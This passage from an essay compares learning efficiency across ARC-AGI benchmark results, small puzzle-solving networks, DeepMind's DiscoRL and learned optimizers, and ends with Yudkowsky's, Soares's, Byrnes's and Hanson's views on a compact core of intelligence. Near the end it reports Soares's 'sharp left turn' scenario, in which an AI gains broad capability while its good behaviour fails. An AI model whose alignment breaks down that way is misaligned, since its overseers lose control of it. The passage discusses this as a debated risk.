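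According to ARC Prize, Astra is efficient because it turns an unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model. It writes the mechanics as logical rules and invents a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Suppose that in an invented game, the arrow keys move a red square, and a gate opens or closes whenever the square crosses a yellow cell. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a record of 50 moves contains over 200,000 numbers. Two rules, the square's position and whether the gate is open record everything that matters in a line or two. The player can then use the rules to plan a route, and this planning doesn't count as an action.

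This resembles what Schema makes other models do, but Astra does it without a harness that tells it to. ARC Prize had predicted in its paper that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models. Its precedent was step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. For the collapse argument, this is a clear case of a learning procedure that people invented and a model later acquired.

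Astra's behaviour also suggests that the inner learner builds new rules from familiar parts. A stored solution would have been of little use, because the private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so Astra had to put together the rules of each game while playing it. The parts must have come from training, since a model that had never met gates, moving objects or logical notation would have had nothing to build with. Human players rely on such parts too. One, for example, tried out the idea of a teleport pipe.

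On Chollet's spectrum from language models to program search, Astra seems to have moved a long way towards program search. However, it is the model's description of a game that is compact. The mechanism that produces these descriptions could be small, or it could depend on thousands of learned habits about objects, notation and planning. ARC Prize's account is consistent with both.

### What Astra may have practised

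The charge about generated practice puzzles applies to the games too, because a lab could train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize's rules are meant to keep such models out of the official ranking, but ARC Prize can't inspect a company's model. OpenAI also doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can say how many games of this kind Astra played before September.

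OpenAI's models went from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with Astra in a few months, all without the provider adapter. This rise has more than one possible explanation. The 25 public games had been available since March, so OpenAI had a template for similar training games and a motive to make them. But part of the earlier shortfall came from the harness. Earlier models scored higher on the public games with different harnesses, which shows that much of the ability existed before Astra.

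OpenAI also reports that Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* and won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's training data ends. These games have much richer rules than ARC's, and practice on small coloured grids is unlikely to explain success in them. But players have written a great deal about *Pokémon*, and *Slay the Spire 2* is the sequel to a popular game, so Sol had relevant knowledge that no player of an ARC game has.

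If OpenAI did train Astra on lookalike games, the result would still not be skill in the strict sense, at least not at any one game. Practice could have taught the model that such games begin with a tutorial, that trying every key once helps, and that the level counter shows when it has won. It could not have taught the model the rules of the private games. Like Harlow's practised monkeys, Astra would have a real ability to learn, though that ability might not extend beyond turn-based games with fixed rules on a grid.

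The private games might also have leaked, because they pass through a company's servers each time its model plays them. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of this. The 55 games it reserves for its competition don't have this problem, but ARC Prize doesn't test the companies' models on them.

### After the games

In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote that it was still far from machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation", and that language models remained tied to task-specific training. By September a model had matched people at adapting to new games, but innovation of that kind remained to be shown.

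According to Faisal, ARC Prize said in December that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples were OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize thinks both proofs draw on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

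If that is right, it weakens ARC Prize's warning in September that the games cover only a narrow format, since the abilities behind them would extend to research mathematics. But the evidence that they are the same abilities is thin. Labs have improved their models at mathematics, programming and games at the same time, and scores would rise together whether the cause was separate training for each or one shared mechanism. To tell which is the cause, someone would have to improve a model at the games alone and see whether it also got better at mathematics.

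ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes it as a test of open-ended innovation, which ARC Prize believes only humans can do today.

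Critics could call this moving the goalposts. ARC Prize openly does so, arguing that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. But the new target differs in kind from the old one. The definition behind the first three tests was about acquiring skills efficiently, and a person can be excellent at that without ever inventing anything.

Invention will also be harder to score. ARC-AGI-3 could count actions because its designers knew what winning meant in every game. A task with a known answer can test only whether the solver independently finds an idea its designer already had. Without a known answer, a judge has to decide whether the solver's idea is new and good. A human baseline will be harder to establish too, because most people could learn an ARC game in twenty minutes, but few could produce an original idea that quickly.

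## Small models and program search on the same puzzles

Frontier models are trained on trillions of words before they attempt the ARC puzzles. Researchers have also tried the same puzzles with networks that start from random weights, one with only 76,000, and with a program that contains no network. Neither the networks nor the program has processed ordinary text. If they learn a new puzzle from a few examples, their efficiency must come from the examples themselves, from other puzzles of the same kind, or from assumptions that people built into the design.

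### Training on the puzzle in hand

A language model with frozen weights adapts to a puzzle only through its activations. In test-time training, a training algorithm also adjusts the weights to fit the puzzle's solved examples before the network answers. The competition rules allow this because only the final answer is secret. Chollet and colleagues credit the method with the top competition scores of 2024 and 2025.

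Three examples are far too few to train a network in the usual way. Researchers make more by data augmentation, which means altering the examples in ways that keep the puzzle valid. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a developer who publishes as mvakde describes a common recipe. For a puzzle with three solved pairs, it works roughly like this:

1. A program turns and mirrors the grids into all eight possible orientations and swaps the colours in 100 different ways. The puzzle now exists in 800 versions, and the three pairs have become 2,400.
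2. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at producing the second grid of each pair from the first.
3. The network completes the unsolved grid in all 800 versions.
4. The program undoes the turns and colour swaps, counts which completed grids occur most often, and submits the top two.

Systems that begin with a pretrained model often keep its weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each puzzle. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested whether these adapters learn from the puzzles' examples. Training a new adapter for each puzzle raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, but replacing the examples' answers with wrong ones eliminated the gain and left accuracy at 2%. So the training had taught the model the puzzles' rules, and hadn't merely made it more familiar with coloured grids.

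A short program can produce all the altered copies from the three pairs, so the copies contain no information about the rule that the originals lack. In Chollet's formula they therefore add nothing to experience. They do carry a prior, the assumption that a puzzle stays valid when rotated or recolored, which comes from people who know how ARC puzzles work.

### What drove HRM

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, announced a network with 27 million weights that solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They named it the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) because it has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a division modeled on the brain. ARC Prize researchers ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, where it solved 32%, and then changed its parts one at a time, as described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

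The hierarchy hardly mattered, because an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. The important part was a loop around the network that feeds HRM's draft answer back in for revision. One round of revision added 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. When limited to one pass at test time, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

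Sapient had trained HRM on the solved examples from 960 puzzles: 400 practice puzzles, 160 from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation puzzles, without their final answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles alone, the score fell only to 31%. Most of HRM's performance thus came from the few examples in each test puzzle and whatever those 400 puzzles had in common.

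HRM receives one grid at a time, with a label that identifies the puzzle and its version, so it never compares a puzzle's examples side by side. Training has to connect each label to a rule, and the trained network can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. The network is therefore only what Chollet calls a skill program, a fixed repertoire that can't learn anything new. The learning efficiency lies entirely in the training procedure.

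### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) drops the brain analogy but keeps the loop. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with two layers and 7 million weights. It works with the question, a current answer, and a scratch space for intermediate results. In the Sudoku version, the network updates the scratch space six times and then revises the answer once. It does this three times per improvement step, for up to 16 steps, so it can run 336 times before giving its final answer.

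After training on about 1,000 very hard sudokus, TRM solved 87% of 423,000 new ones, while HRM solved 55%. A version of TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions solved 80%. With so little data, a bigger network may have more room to memorise, as some of the small transformers trained on invented tasks did. TRM scored 45% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 8% on the second, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% at the time.

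mvakde objects to the figure of 7 million weights. TRM also trains a separate list of numbers for each version of each puzzle, which brings the total above 300 million. That is a fair complaint about size, but the lists start out empty of knowledge about the puzzles, and training fills them from the examples. They don't amount to a large stock of earlier learning.

Later designs have scored a little higher with the same kind of data. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% on the two sets with TRM's data and augmentations. It also cites URM, a larger related model that scored 53.8% and 16.0% after twice as much training.

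### One puzzle and nothing else

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present CompressARC, a system with 76,000 weights. It starts the weights at random values for every puzzle and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve.

It treats the puzzle as a compression problem, looking for the shortest program that prints all of the puzzle's grids, with the missing grid filled in any way. A program that stored the grids cell by cell would be long, while one that contained the rule could be much shorter. Applying the same rule to the missing grid adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the shortest program will probably get that grid right. This applies the preference for short descriptions from Solomonoff induction to a single puzzle.

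Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu search among programs of one form. Each consists of a small network that turns a table of random numbers into a completed puzzle. Training adjusts the network and the table to reduce

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}$$

The first term measures how much information the table holds, as its distance from pure noise. μ and Σ are the averages and spreads of the table's numbers, which training can change, and N(0, I) is standard noise. The second term measures how much information it takes to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. The missing grid appears in neither term. The answer is the network's output for that grid after 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes.

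In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its position. After 50 steps the network drew the lines in the right places. After 350 it coloured the side boxes correctly, but its prediction for the middle box was still uncertain. When Liao and Gu inspected the table at the end, 14 of its 18 parts held no information. The other four encoded the positions of the lines and a list matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

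CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles this way, which is the clearest evidence that a system can learn some new puzzles without having learned anything before. But much is built into its design, which Liao and Gu call "heavily engineered". The network treats every orientation, colouring and ordering of the examples as equally likely from the start, so it needs no altered copies of the puzzles. It has built-in operations for shifting a pattern by one cell or carrying a value along a row, and separate storage for facts such as which colour belongs to which column. Liao and Gu used the 400 practice puzzles to decide what to build in.

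A U-Net, a standard network for images, solved 0.75% of the puzzles when trained on the examples of one puzzle at a time. It didn't have the compression objective, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison still shows how little an ordinary network learns from three examples without preparation.

### A plain transformer for 67 cents

A less specialised network can do better if it trains on many puzzles together. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer that trains from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents cover both training and answering. The transformer trains on about a thousand puzzles, including the solved examples of the test puzzles, and has no loop like those in HRM and TRM.

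When mvakde trained the same model on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would also drop to about CompressARC's level under those conditions. So mvakde's model and CompressARC, two very different networks, each solved a fifth of the puzzles when trained only on the puzzle being solved, and training on a thousand other puzzles more than doubled the score of mvakde's model. This is meta-learning on a tiny scale. Baxter's theory predicts such a gain, since what the puzzles share has to be learned only once.

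The gain depended on two design choices. One is a position code that records each cell's row, column and grid, so that a cell in the first grid of a pair lines up with the same cell in the second. Without it, the network receives the cells as one long line and has to learn that some distant entries are vertical neighbours. The other is a single label shared by all examples of a puzzle, which indicates that they all follow one rule. Removing either one cut the score to 24%, hardly more than the model got from single puzzles. mvakde dislikes such assumptions and wants to eliminate augmentation too, but the results suggest that a thousand puzzles are too few for the network to learn these assumptions from data.

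The set-up has also drawn the objection that the network trains on the examples of every test puzzle at once, while a person sees one puzzle at a time. mvakde accepts this as a valid point.

### Search without a network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, is a program that writes other programs, each a human-readable candidate rule for a puzzle. It contains no neural network. It scores a candidate by how well it compresses the examples, which rewards both accuracy and shortness, and improves the candidates by evolutionary search. Trying programs blindly would take far too long, so pattern-matchers based on the Core Knowledge assumptions guide the search towards promising ones.

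AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. This is impressive next to the small networks' results, but the puzzles were public while Case and Danger were working, and people who write pattern-matchers can learn from them. AlexNot is more than a set of puzzle tricks, because a variant recovers known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements.

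| System | Size | Trained on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million weights | 960 puzzles | 41% (hidden puzzles: 32%) | 2% (hidden puzzles) | $1.48 a puzzle |
| TRM | 7 million, plus labels | Public puzzles | 45% | 8% | Three days on four data-centre chips |
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | The one puzzle | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes a puzzle |
| mvakde's transformer | Eight layers | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% | 67 cents in total |
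| AlexNot | No weights | Nothing | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |

### How much the designers supplied

Chollet would accept at least some of this built-in knowledge, since a four-year-old already understands objects and symmetry. By that standard, the small systems show that a learner can solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 with little knowledge beyond what the test assumes. None of them needed anything like the knowledge in a frontier model, so learning from three examples can't require the facts and skills that pretraining provides.

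But the designs also contain knowledge of the format, for instance that the grids come in pairs and that colours are interchangeable. An engineer who moved CompressARC to a different kind of problem would have to work out new symmetries and operations. HRM and TRM are somewhat more flexible, since the same basic design also learns sudokus and mazes, but only after separate training on each. All of these systems depend on people to adapt them, whereas a language model can work on an ARC puzzle, a grammar book or a fictional legal code without anyone redesigning it.

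ARC-AGI-1 scores may also overstate what small systems can do. Liao and Gu note that a brute-force search through possible rules solved 40% of the private puzzles without any training. According to Case and Danger, when ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-2, it removed every puzzle that brute force could solve. The small systems drop to 16% or less on that set, far below the frontier models. In slides about another network with 7 million weights, Xinwang Chen et al. (2026) list its remaining weaknesses as counting, comparison and combining several steps, the last of which matters most on ARC-AGI-2.

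### The 2026 competition

Competition entries are harder to classify. The 2025 winner, NVARC, began with a pretrained language model of 4 billion weights. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), NVARC's makers then trained the model on 3.26 million augmented samples, many of them from generated puzzles, and gave it a new adapter for every test puzzle. NVARC won with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version later reached 29.72%. Adding AlexNot raised the score to 31.53%, so the program search evidently solved a few puzzles the network missed.

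Yi-Chia Chen's entry won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that three other teams also passed 85%. Because Chen's system ran offline, it can't have consulted a frontier model, but it could have included a pretrained model, as NVARC did. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports whether it did, or how many generated puzzles it trained on. Until those details are known, Chen's score can't count as evidence that efficient learning needs little prior training.

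A network with 76 million weights bears more directly on the question, because its makers trained it from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which despite its name uses puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The released NVARC model scored lower with about fifty times as many weights. Faisal doesn't say what the network trained on, and "from scratch" means only that the weights started random.

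The training data could still have supplied a lot of knowledge. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes two ways of making extra puzzles. The programs in re-arc generate endless new examples of the rules in the original practice puzzles. In BARC, researchers had a language model write programs that generate puzzles with new rules. A small network trained on puzzles like BARC's can learn a language model's assumptions about what a puzzle might contain without training on any text. The winning entries are open source, so other researchers can retrain them with fewer generated puzzles and see how far the scores fall.

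## A learning rule discovered by machine

A language model stores its method for learning new tasks in the same weights as everything else it knows, so the two are hard to tell apart. They are separate in DiscoRL, a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (*Nature*, 2025). The researchers trained a network solely to teach other networks, and released its weights for anyone to use on new problems.

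In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and an update rule adjusts its network towards whatever brings more reward. People have written these rules for decades. One of them, DQN, trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose the network estimates that a move will bring 10 points. The move brings 3, and the network estimates that 9 more will follow from the new position. Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, the rule raises the first estimate towards 12. Updating an estimate using a later estimate is called bootstrapping.

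### How one network teaches others

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, their summary of the project, explain how they replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, the meta-network:

1. Many agents play, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs extra predictions to which the researchers gave no meaning.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's play, including the agent's outputs and rewards. It then produces targets, meaning the outputs that the agent should have given.
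3. Each agent's weights move a little towards its targets.
4. An outer process measures how well the agents now play, and works back through their updates to find which change to the meta-network would have made them play better.

The outer process uses this approximation:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\right]$$

Here η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for an agent's weights and J for the reward the agent collects. The first factor is how the agent's weights would differ if the rule were slightly different, and the second is how the reward depends on those weights. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first updates it gives the agent are meaningless.

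Once the meta-network is trained, the researchers freeze it and use it to teach new agents that start from random weights. It never sees the screen, so it can't store what a ladder or an enemy looks like. In Chollet's terms, it is almost purely a meta-learning prior, with very little knowledge of the things in a game. It is also small, with 754,778 weights according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of the released rule to another software framework. At four bytes each, the weights would take about three megabytes.

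### Performance on old and new games

The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 beat all earlier published rules on this benchmark and took less time than MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game.

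Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to train it. On ProcGen, where a program generates the levels at random, it beat the published methods in the comparison. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On the dungeon game NetHack, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the hand-made intermediate goals that entrants often use.

The researchers then trained a second rule, Disco103, on the Atari games plus 46 environments from ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. The gain on ProcGen is unsurprising, since Disco103 had trained on it. It also reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's result on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which is more telling because it had trained on neither. Disco103 also used about twice as much computing, so the variety of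 its training environments may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained an earlier rule only on toy environments, and it achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. As with the small transformers, rules trained on a wider range of tasks generalized more broadly.

The meta-network learned a form of bootstrapping, a technique people had already invented, in which its targets depend on the agent's later predictions. But the predictions also contain information that ordinary reward estimates lack, such as how undecided the agent will be later, and they often spike just before a large reward.

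Disco103 is an efficient learner only by the standards of reinforcement learning. A full Atari experiment takes 200 million steps per game, which would be 38 days of continuous play even if each step were a single frame. A person, drawing on prior knowledge, understands most of these games within minutes.

### Disco103 in other researchers' hands

Two papers from 2026 compare Disco103 with DQN on smaller problems, where Disco103's advantage is much less clear. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on two control tasks and four Atari games. The Atari agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. Gaspard also used DeepMind's procedure to train a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games that were random neural networks. The table shows average scores, and higher is better.

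| Task | GREMLIN before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks, although DQN is about a decade older. The agents had a fiftieth of the usual experience and very small networks, so the test doesn't contradict DeepMind's results. It suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions like those it was trained in.

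GREMLIN's results show the limits of narrow training more directly. On four new games from the same generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the human-designed tasks, it always beat its untrained version but never beat DQN. However, it trained for only about 1/150 as many steps as Disco57, so more training might help as much as more variety.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how well Disco103 adapts when the effects of the actions are swapped partway through Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Disco103's agents recovered much better than DQN's at first, but this was because DQN was learning from a larger store of past experience, much of which the swap had made misleading. When Luo made the stores the same size, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and clearing DQN's store at the moment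 of the swap increased its lead.

Luo also found that Disco103 does some learning of its own. It keeps a running memory over each agent's training, so it can change how it trains the agent while its own weights stay frozen. With this memory, it could train agents to play Catch when rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo kept erasing the memory, Disco103 failed with the smaller rewards.

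DeepMind trained the rule on agents playing alone, but *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) uses it to train agents that work in teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a human-designed rule for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In short runs of a navigation task, however, a team's score rose even though the agent trained with Disco103 got slightly worse, because its partner improved enough to make up for it.

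### Learned optimizers

DiscoRL learns what an agent should aim for, but it uses a hand-written optimizer, Adam, to turn that aim into weight changes. An optimizer determines how far to move each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers have also tried to replace hand-written optimizers with learned ones.

The most ambitious attempt was VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained on a very wide range of small training problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is a Google chip for neural networks). It beat versions of Adam with a well-chosen step size on all 83 test problems, and on about half it was more than four times as fast. The test problems resembled the training ones, though the researchers also found that VeLO succeeded on some less similar problems.

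It failed on problems that differed too much in size or kind:

- On models with more than about 500 million weights, it fell behind ordinary optimizers and sometimes became unstable.
- On runs longer than about 200,000 steps, it got worse, and in one case the extra training made the final result worse than a shorter run.
- In a reinforcement learning task with a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse than Adam, and under one training method the robot only learned to stand still.

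Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, 2023) then tested VeLO on four standard problems against optimizers with their default settings, and it didn't consistently beat them. It was also sensitive to the one number the user has to supply, the planned length of the run. Setting this to three-quarters of the time limit helped VeLO reach the training target on one problem but made it miss the target on another.

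VeLO's broad training makes it hard to believe that training on varied tasks is enough for an optimizer to generalize far beyond them. The optimizer in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) generalized further than VeLO after training for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of tiny images, less than a five-hundred-thousandth of VeLO's chip-hours. It trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than anything in its own training, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned version of Adam.

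Moudgil and colleagues attribute this largely to their own decision to rescale every update to a standard size. The network then only has to learn the update's pattern, and the user sets the overall step size by hand. VeLO had to learn how large its steps should be, and what it learned on small models didn't carry over to large ones. Designers can therefore help a learner generalize by removing the part of the problem that varies most between tasks.

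The learned optimizer in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) borrows even more from people, because it first imitates a hand-written optimizer and then trains to surpass it. It beat Muon, a strong recent hand-written optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) worked on runs of 100,000 steps after training on runs of only 160, though in the main experiments Adam trained the language models' input and output layers.

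### The regress

Disco103 and VeLO are learned, but people wrote the learning rules that trained them. For Disco103, the DeepMind researchers chose the method for improving the meta-network, the form of the agents, and the principle that agents learn by moving towards targets. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes and moves towards those that work better. Someone could train these outer rules too, but only with another rule.

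The part of a learning system that people write can be very simple. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Google Research, 2021) describes AutoML-Zero as learning whole algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It still needed a separate procedure to search through the candidate algorithms.

A defender of the distinction between learning efficiency and skill can argue that this chain has to end. Every trained learner needs an earlier learner to train it, so at least one learner was not trained. The engineers' ability to invent rules came from their upbringing and from evolution. Evolution was not trained, since it happens wherever things copy themselves with small variations and some copies survive better than others. So not every learning ability is an acquired skill, and step 4 of the collapse argument can't be true of all of them.

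I think the chain does end, but the process at its end is a poor candidate for intelligence. Evolution took billions of years to produce an animal that can learn chess. In Gaspard's experiment, agents using the untrained rule scored within 0.01 of random play on the generated games, on a scale where DQN scores 1. The unacquired starting point contributed very little of the eventual efficiency.

The defender can reply that the initial design limits everything learned later. A meta-network that only outputs targets can't give its agents a better memory, just as Baxter's learner can't find a prior that its designers left out. This is true, but such a limit is itself a prior, so the defender has conceded most of step 5.

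The hand-written learning rule that starts the process may also be absent from the finished system. VeLO was trained partly on the task of training other learned optimizers, so in principle it could train its own successor. Programmers do something similar with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. They write the first version in an older language, use it to compile a version written in the new one, and then discard the original. A learning system built this way would no longer contain the hand-written rule it started from, and it would be strange if its intelligence depended on whether that rule was still there.

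Skill and skill-acquisition efficiency can be distinguished even when the learner was itself learned. When Disco103 trains one agent on Breakout and another on Qbert, the Breakout agent is useless at Qbert, but the rule works for both. The agents have skills and the rule has some learning efficiency, which would be equally true if a person had written the rule. As with in-context learning, Disco103 is a skill program in Chollet's vocabulary if the task is teaching agents, and part of the intelligent system if the task is Breakout.

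## What the cases imply for a compact core and for a large repertoire

Each learner in the cases has a different history. The table lists what trained each one, what it does with a new task, how far that works, how large the learner is and whether the ability appeared suddenly.

| Learner | Outer learner and its experience | Inner learner | Reach | Size and suddenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian learner | Bayes' rule applied across earlier tasks | Bayes' rule applied to one task | Any rule with a prior above zero, but slow on those it doesn't expect | A one-line rule plus a prior of any size; gradual |
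| Harlow's monkeys | Evolution and monkey life, then 344 object problems | An expectation that food stays under one object | New pairs of objects, and little else | One line, if it is a rule at all; gradual |
| People | Evolution and upbringing, with about 200 million tokens of language | Unknown | The widest of all, with gaps | A 750-megabyte genome and a far larger adult brain; gradual |
| Small transformers | Training on up to millions of invented tasks | A general method, or a choice among stored tasks | New tasks of the same family, sometimes a little beyond | Small; sudden in some runs |
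| Large language models | Training on trillions of tokens | Recognition of familiar tasks, plus some learning of new ones | Invented laws and languages, unreliably | Up to terabytes; better with size |
| GPT-6 Astra on the ARC games | Training that OpenAI has not disclosed | Writing down a game's rules and planning with them | Unseen games on a grid; beyond that, unclear | Undisclosed; scores leapt within months, partly because of software |
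| Small networks on ARC puzzles | Nothing, or about a thousand puzzles, plus the designers' assumptions | A training algorithm that fits the puzzle's examples | Puzzles in the same format | 76,000 weights at the smallest; no known jump |
| Disco103 | A hand-written process run over 103 environments | A network that sets targets for other networks | Many kinds of game, with no clear advantage on small problems | Three megabytes; no known jump |

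Every learner in the table can do some tasks that its outer learner never trained it on, but all of them have limits. Even people do worse than a crude mechanical rule at finding the longest route through a few dots. So training can produce more than narrow competence, but it hasn't produced a learner that works on everything.

The length of a learner's description is a poor guide to how well it handles new tasks. A transformer that stores thousands of tasks has a longer description than one that has found the general method, but it fails on new tasks. The variety of the training tasks is a better guide. Monkeys that practised on six pairs of objects gained no advantage on later problems, and small transformers trained on few tasks stored them. The learned optimizers are an exception, since Celo2 had far narrower training than VeLO but worked better on large models.

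The cases provide little evidence about whether a broad learning ability appears suddenly. The sudden improvement in Kirsch and colleagues' transformers depended on how the researchers set up the training. Astra's leap involved both new training and new software. In none of the cases did researchers observe a broad learning ability suddenly appear in a large model.

### The case for a compact core

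Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. Without it, he thinks, there would be only many unrelated special-purpose solutions, and humans could not have walked on the Moon. He says the structure suits any highly ordered environment.

He also has an argument for why training would find this structure. Questions such as "What is the world like?" and "How do I find out?" have something close to a single answer. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and a system with a bad way of forming beliefs keeps making them. Training corrects both, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same answers.

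Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, calls that place an attractor well. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he says that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as sums about apples and sums about pebbles both teach arithmetic. He expects that some team's AI will eventually slide into the well and master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour, which has no such well, to fail at the same time. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky repeated the warning for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which treats intelligence as predicting and steering the world.

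Neither of them needs the core to be inborn. Yudkowsky describes an outer process that puts abilities into a system until the system becomes a powerful optimizer itself, which is close to an outer and an inner learner. He can therefore accept the collapse argument as a claim about the core's origin without changing his view.

Steven Byrnes, who raised the objection about learning to drive, also expects a fairly simple core but thinks that language models lack it. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it runs one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units, starts from random settings, and has to grow from a small genome. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes guesses that once somebody finds out, training a system to human level will take about one consumer graphics card. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to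 superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of research.

Byrnes uses a restaurant to contrast his view with the usual one. People who expect language models to run a restaurant tend to imagine a project that collects emails and files from successful owners, builds a simulated restaurant and trains a model on both. Byrnes expects a future system to take over a restaurant and figure out how to run it, as a new owner does. The language-model project would need the outer learner again for every new trade, while Byrnes's system would need only its inner learner.

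### The case for a repertoire

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, which he wrote in 2011 after they debated again in person, Hanson says the key issue is the size and power of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. He thinks they are small. In his view, most of the value of innovation comes from many modest improvements, and most successes in AI have come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He grants that academic fields often reduce to simple essences, but he expects intelligence to be more like an organism or an industrial economy, which improves through lots of little things.

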